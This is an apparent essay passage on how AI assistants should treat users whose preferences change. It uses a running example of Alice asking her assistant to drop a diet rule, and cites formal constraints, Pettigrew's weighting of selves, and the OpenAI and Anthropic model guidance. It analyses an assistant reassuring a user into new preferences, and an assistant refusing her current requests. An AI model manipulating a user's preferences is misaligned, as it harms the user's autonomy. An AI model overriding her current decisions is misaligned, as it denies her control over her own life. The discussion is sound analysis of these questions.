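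Obstruction is less obvious, because nothing seems to happen. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" to describe how a simple measure of something valuable can crowd out the rest of it. For example, a student who cares about learning starts to watch her grades and gradually stops noticing what they leave out. If Alice's assistant counts calories, she may start to judge dinner by its calorie count. She might otherwise have discovered that she cares more about cooking with friends, but the count would not draw her attention to that.

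An assistant that works efficiently from a fixed profile can make it harder for a person to notice that their criteria should change. A manager who reads job applications may realize halfway through that the company needs a different sort of person. Software that ranks the applications by the original criteria will sort them faster, but it won't prompt the manager to reconsider those criteria.

John Stuart Mill's case for liberty suggests that this can harm even people whose values stay the same and who may have no complaint. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds, even about things they feel sure of now. An assistant that kept refusing the Alice who had read and thought for a month would interfere with that ability.

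### Limits on the course of preferences

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop over time. In their proposal, the system tries to maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of events, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints. They call the constraints meta-preferences. Here is how our two cases fare:

| Constraint | What it requires | Alice reads | The assistant reassures her |
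|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict among her urges, goals, identity and values | Conflict falls | Conflict falls |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by her final preferences | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected growth in the factual errors behind her preferences | Errors probably shrink | Errors grow if the reassurance is false |
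| Bounded influence | Limited departure from a baseline | Depends on whether the assistant prompted the reading | Probably exceeds a strict limit |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants | She can keep investigating | She stops looking |

Coherence doesn't help to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The original Alice craved burgers in bad weeks and disapproved of the craving. She could end that conflict either by overcoming the craving or by giving up the disapproval, and an assistant may find the second much easier to bring about.

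The constraint on beliefs works better. Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and they report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. Reading about nutrition changes a person in this way, at least in part. But suppose Alice had been too worried at the start, and the assistant soothed her using only true statements, each chosen for its effect on her mood. Her beliefs would become more accurate, but the assistant would also wear down her concern for her health, and the constraint would allow this.

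Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences Alice is expected to have at step t with the assistant and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. The assistant must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is the total budget for influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as the largest shift allowed in a single step, meant to limit the speed of change.

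Suppose we measure Alice's preferences by how much higher she rates salad than fast food. The gap starts at 3 and would stay there under the baseline. The assistant's reassurance lowers it by half a point a week for eight weeks, to −1, where it stays. The distances from the baseline in those weeks are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4, which add up to 18. Every later week adds another 4 to the total, even if the assistant does nothing further to change her. If the budget is 100, the total exceeds it in week 29.

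So the budget counts how long a change lasts as well as its size. Pushing Alice four points for one week and then letting her return counts as 4, whereas a lasting one-point improvement counts as 52 over a year. That is a strange way to treat education, because people hope its effects will last.

The limit per step also doesn't quite match its description, because as written it caps Alice's total distance from the baseline, however fast or slowly she changes. If δ_max is 1, a one-point shift overnight is allowed, but a drift of half a point a week breaks the limit in week three. To limit the speed, the formula would have to compare each step with the one before.

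Using expected preferences also misses changes that cancel out on average. If an assistant were equally likely to raise Alice's concern for health by three points or lower it by three, Δ would be zero, even though she would certainly notice either change. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would fix this, and the definition is easy to change.

Nobody has tested the five constraints together on people or in simulation. Kanwal and Tran call their account a sketch, and leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance and error, how large the limits should be, and which baseline to use. They also don't say who should choose the baseline.

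The choice of baseline can decide our pair of cases. If Alice would have read the same articles without her assistant, the reading counts as no influence. If the assistant recommended them, the reading counts in full, and the formula treats the resulting shift the same as an equal shift from reassurance. A company could choose its existing product as the baseline, and then whatever that product already does to people would count as no influence. Alice could choose the baseline herself, but she might choose differently before and after being reassured.

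### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew accepts that a person's selves can disagree and asks how the present one should decide on behalf of them all. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose chief executive changes over time. Each self rates a possible life as a whole, and the present self gives that life a weighted average of the ratings:

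value of a life = (weight of each self × that self's rating of the life), added up over the selves in that life

In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or join the police. She now rates life as a conservation officer 5 and life in the police 3. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate her life there 10. Suppose her present self gets weight a, her future self gets 1 − a, and her past selves get none. Then joining the police is worth 3a + 10(1 − a) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if a is less than 5/7.

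Past selves can count too. Suppose the Alice who read about nutrition is choosing tonight's dinner and gives her former self a weight of p:

salad: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

fast food: 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

Salad is the better choice once p is more than a quarter. Pettigrew thinks a present self can owe something to a past self that made sacrifices for it. If Alice is healthy because she ate salads for a year, she has some reason to honor the wishes of the self who ate them. She may also give less weight to selves whose values are far from her own. These considerations narrow the range of reasonable weights but don't determine exact ones. The calculation also requires ratings on a common scale, which Pettigrew thinks we can construct.

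Averaging a person's present and future values corrects a fault in simply asking them before and after a change which option they prefer. Pettigrew imagines someone who rates parenthood 128 and life without children 120. If he adopts, he will rate parenthood 12 and life without children 8. He prefers parenthood both times, even though he would be miserable either way once he had a child. With a weight of three quarters on his present values, parenthood averages 99 and staying childless 120. In a happier version, the prospective parent rates parenthood 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, against 12 for a life without children. Parenthood then averages 38, so a nudge toward it can be legitimate even though he doesn't want it yet. Pettigrew requires the weighted values to favor a nudge both before and after it.

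Now let the assistant consider whether to reassure Alice. Say that she rates a life under her old rule 5 and would go on doing so, and rates a life of carefree burgers 2. If reassurance would make her rate the carefree life f, and her present self has a weight of three quarters, that life is worth

¾ × 2 + ¼ × f = 1.5 + f/4

This exceeds 5 once f is above 14. An assistant would fail the test if it made her moderately content but pass if it made her ecstatic, so the test gives it a stronger case for changing her if it is more effective at doing so.

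Giving distant selves less weight helps. If f is 20, the carefree life is worth 6.5 with the original weights, but only 3.8 if the future self's weight drops to a tenth. However, the Alice who changed her mind by reading may end up just as far from where she began, and her future self's weight would drop by the same amount.

A better repair relies on each self rating a whole life, including how it came about. The original Alice might rate the carefree life 2 if she reached it by reading and −20 if she reached it by reassurance. With f at 20 and the original weights, the life reached by reassurance is then worth −10, and the assistant should leave her alone. This puts numbers on the earlier idea of endorsing a process in advance. The repair protects only people who mind manipulation strongly enough, and a persuasive assistant might first teach them not to mind.

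We could also give no weight to selves that manipulation produced. Pettigrew mentions values that come from a knock on the head or a drug, but doesn't settle whether they should count. He would let a person ignore a self whose values are morally abhorrent, but a fondness for burgers isn't morally abhorrent. In his work on nudges, Pettigrew objects on different grounds to a government that shapes people's ends when they haven't settled how to weigh their future selves. He argues that since nobody is the sole author of their ends, the problem must be that the government is too powerful to be allowed this role. He suggests that this objection may also apply to other actors with great power over a person's life. An assistant that Alice consults about everything is closer to that description than someone who writes an article on nutrition.

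When an assistant is deciding whether to create the reassured Alice, it makes sense to give her no weight, because the assistant then gains nothing from her future contentment. But once she exists, she is the person the assistant is feeding, and still giving her no weight would mean years of refusing her the dinners she wants because of something that was done to her. The assistant could serve her the burger she now wants, provided that its designers don't count her enjoyment in favor of the months of reassurance that led to it.

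## What an assistant can do when it cannot tell

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the best way to treat a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic about AI assistants, because people help each other acceptably without such a definition. If Alice had asked a flatmate to hide the takeaway menus and then wanted them back, the flatmate would probably ask whether she was sure. An assistant can ask too, and a rough calculation shows when it should.

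### Comply, refuse or ask

Let p be the probability that Alice's request reflects a real change in her values. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dropping her rule costs 6 if her values haven't changed, refusing costs 4 if they have, and asking costs 1 because questions are a nuisance. Suppose also that her answer is always right. The expected losses are:

comply: 6(1 − p)

refuse: 4p

ask: 1

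If p is 1/2, these come to 3, 2 and 1, so the assistant should ask. It doesn't need a precise estimate of p, since asking is best for any p between 1/4 and 5/6.

The result changes if complying only means ordering one meal, and a mistake about that costs 1:

| Cost of wrongly complying | Comply | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (dropping the rule) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (one meal) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

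For one meal, asking Alice is never better than complying, because the question is as bad for her as the mistake it might prevent. She asked the assistant to drop the rule and order the food, but it can order tonight's burger and leave the rule in place.

However, the losses from single meals can add up over a diet. An assistant that reasons this way every evening for a week could cause a total loss of 7, more than the loss of 6 from dropping the rule. It should therefore count the exceptions it has already made.

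The 6 also rests on the assumption that serving a passing wish is a mistake. It may not be a mistake if Alice has always wanted an easy dinner whenever she has a terrible week.

### When the answer comes from the same bad week

The calculation's weakest assumption is that Alice's answer is always right. On a stressful evening she may say that she has thought it over and no longer cares about her health, and she may mean it. Let q be the probability that she says this although her values haven't changed, and suppose that she always says it if they have. If the assistant asks and then does what she says, the expected loss is

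1 + 6(1 − p)q

When p is one half, asking and obeying gives a loss of 1 + 3q. Refusing outright gives a loss of 2, so asking is better only if q is below one third. If q is 1, asking and obeying gives a loss of 4, which is worse than complying without asking.

A more specific question might lower q. If the assistant asks Alice whether she wants the rule gone only tonight or next month too, she can get her burger without saying that her values have changed. But she may still assume that she will feel the same way next month as she does tonight. Asking every evening isn't a solution either, because seven questions carry a total penalty of 7, and she would soon be confirming without reading.

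The assistant has to decide about dinner tonight, but it can ask about the rule later. Suppose q is one half tonight and one tenth next Tuesday, after her deadline. Asking about the rule tonight and obeying the answer gives an expected loss of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Ordering one burger now and asking about the rule on Tuesday gives 0.5 for the meal, 1 for the question and 0.3 for the remaining risk of a wrong answer, or 1.8. Refusing tonight and asking on Tuesday also gives 1.8 if wrongly refusing one dinner is a loss of 1. So the gain comes from asking later, whatever she eats tonight.

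But by choosing when to ask, the assistant also chooses whether Alice is rested or stressed when she answers. If it asks only on quiet mornings, it will act on her rested answers even on stressful evenings. Asking in both conditions would be fairer. If her answers match, the assistant can follow them. If they differ, further questions are unlikely to help.

While it waits, the assistant should prefer steps that Alice can easily undo. It can suspend her rule until Sunday instead of deleting it, or skip one vegetable delivery instead of canceling the subscription. A suspension should have an end date, because a month of burgers can create a habit that restoring the rule won't remove.

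The assistant should also record both of Alice's statements and the circumstances of each. A useful note would be: "Asked for fast food and to drop the health rule. Deadline Friday, little sleep. Ordered once. Rule suspended until Sunday. Ask again Tuesday." The assistant can later use the note to tell roughly when her values changed, if they did, or to learn something about her stressful weeks if they didn't. Alice should be able to read and correct this record. She also has reason to care who uses it, since an assistant rewarded for food orders could learn from it when she is easiest to tempt.

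### "Refuse me if I ask"

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. Alice's instruction works the same way. She wrote it for an evening like this one, and it does nothing if the assistant gives in at her first request. She may also have relied on the assistant to refuse, perhaps by keeping the delivery app on her phone or not asking a friend to check on her. The ability to bind oneself is also a kind of freedom, and she loses it if nobody will ever hold her to anything.

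On the other hand, Alice couldn't foresee everything when she set the rule. Her doctor may since have cleared her to eat what she likes, or she may have thought about the rule for a month and rejected it. An assistant that can never accept a revocation will sometimes enforce a rule on someone who no longer has the goal it served. The assistant may also have misunderstood the rule. Today a refusal is mostly an inconvenience, since Alice can open the app and order for herself. A refusal would matter much more if the assistant controlled her payments and did all her shopping.

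The assistant can avoid much of the conflict by treating a request for a burger differently from a request to change the rule. It can refuse the burger and still let Alice revoke the rule, as long as revoking it on a bad night takes more than asking twice. For example, Alice could decide in advance that a burger order waits twenty minutes and a change to the rule takes effect after three days.

The length of the delay determines what it can protect her from. Twenty minutes may outlast a craving, but not a terrible week. A week would outlast most deadlines, but if her request is about tonight's dinner, a delay that long amounts to a refusal. If her values really have changed, a three-day delay keeps her under a rule she no longer wants for three more days, whereas an irrevocable rule could bind her for years. The assistant also needs only to tell her when the delay ends, not to work out what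 is wrong with her.

When Alice is stressed, she may well object to the delay too. The assistant can answer that she chose it, which it couldn't say if it had imposed the delay because she seemed tired. She could also set the rule to lapse after three months unless she renews it. Some exceptions can't wait. For example, a rule against sweets has to be lifted immediately if the person has diabetes and her blood sugar is dangerously low.

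### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI has published a rule for almost exactly this case. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an example in which a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first. If the user says to order it anyway, the model should do so, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model should not check first when the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, presumably because the instruction wasn't meant to cover that.

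Under this rule, Alice gets her burger without any questions because she explicitly told the assistant to disregard her instruction. If she had only asked for a burger, the assistant would have asked her one question first. The assistant never has to decide whether stress or new values explain the request. This is an advantage because an assistant that doesn't act on a theory of what Alice truly wants can't use one to justify overruling her.

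Mowshowitz calls the rule a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making an override take considerable effort. He has a point about Alice, because after one bad evening she will know what to say, and from then on q is close to 1. The question may still stop an order she would have regretted within a minute, but it won't help much during a terrible week. A delay she chose would protect her more and still leave the final decision with her.

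In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. A model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So an assistant can't refuse Alice merely because it expects her to be sorry on Tuesday. Her original instruction is different because it was a decision she did make. OpenAI's rule gives priority to the more recent decision, which is clear and easy to apply, but it doesn't explain why a decision Alice makes when tired should override the one she made earlier to prepare for that situation.

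According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new Model Spec also says that a model comparing job offers may use priorities it remembers from the user, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. An assistant could do the same with Alice's dinners by telling her that it is leaving out burgers because of what she asked for in the spring.

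Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model Claude to attend to what a user wants right now, the goals behind the request, and standards the user hasn't mentioned. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask, and it shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

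All of this is relevant to Alice's case, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should order her for dinner. Her right to decide about her own life supports both ordering the burger and following her earlier instruction, since both were her decisions. Anthropic asks Claude to balance the considerations but doesn't assign them weights, and it acknowledges that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question.

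Anthropic thinks strict rules for Claude make the most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Alice could give the second reason for her own rule, because she didn't trust the judgment she would have on a bad evening.

Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said that they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. By this standard, Alice may rely on an assistant to refuse her burgers if all she wants is healthier dinners. If she hopes to learn to resist burgers by herself, the assistant should help her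 plan for bad evenings and refuse less as she improves. However, the standard doesn't specify which version of Alice should do the reflecting.

Both documents describe what a company wants from its models, and the models don't always comply. In an evaluation that predates the new Model Spec, OpenAI found overall compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Those averages don't show how often a model correctly handles an instruction like Alice's. A model also has to notice that a new request conflicts with an old instruction, and models often miss changes that users don't spell out.

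### Correcting a system by clicking differently

Many systems never prompt users for clarification. If Alice's delivery app learns only from what she opens and how long she stays, she has to correct it through her behavior. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead a user in her position must look to do this.

In its model, the deliberate part of a person decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive part decides how long to stay. Item a is tempting and holds everyone's attention longer, but item b is more rewarding for some users, including ours. The algorithm is designed to capture attention and has no direct information about which kind of user it is serving, so it starts with an estimate based on users in general and updates it whenever someone opens or skips an item.

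If enough other users really do prefer the tempting item, mild reluctance won't change the algorithm's mind. A user then gains by refusing the tempting item only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) and r(b) are what the two items are worth to her, and γ is how much she values each step compared with the one before. The left side is her effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead she looks.

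Suppose browsing salads is worth 5 to Alice and browsing burgers is worth 4. If she skips the burgers, she gives up 4 now and gains 1 at every later step once the app adjusts, so skipping is worthwhile only if her horizon is longer than 5 steps. If burgers were worth only 2 to her, a horizon longer than 1.67 steps would be enough. The app is therefore hardest to correct when the temptation is almost as good as what she really wants, although she then has less to gain from each correction. A user whose horizon is too short accepts the burgers every time and her losses keep growing, while a user who looks far enough ahead loses only a fixed amount.

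A "not interested" button makes this easier. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and burgers hold her attention twice as long as salads. By the paper's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

The paper treats a person's interests as fixed within a session but allows them to differ between sessions. One of its examples is a listener who wants calm music while working and a favorite singer while relaxing. Similarly, Alice in a terrible week could count as a different type of user from Alice in an ordinary week.

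The burden may well be heavier in practice than in the model, which assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Alice may be unsure how much she enjoys salads, and she can't see what the app has inferred from last week's orders. With an assistant that can read, she could just type "that was only the deadline". This would take a few seconds, and she wouldn't have to give up any dinners, provided the assistant records the message and acts on it.
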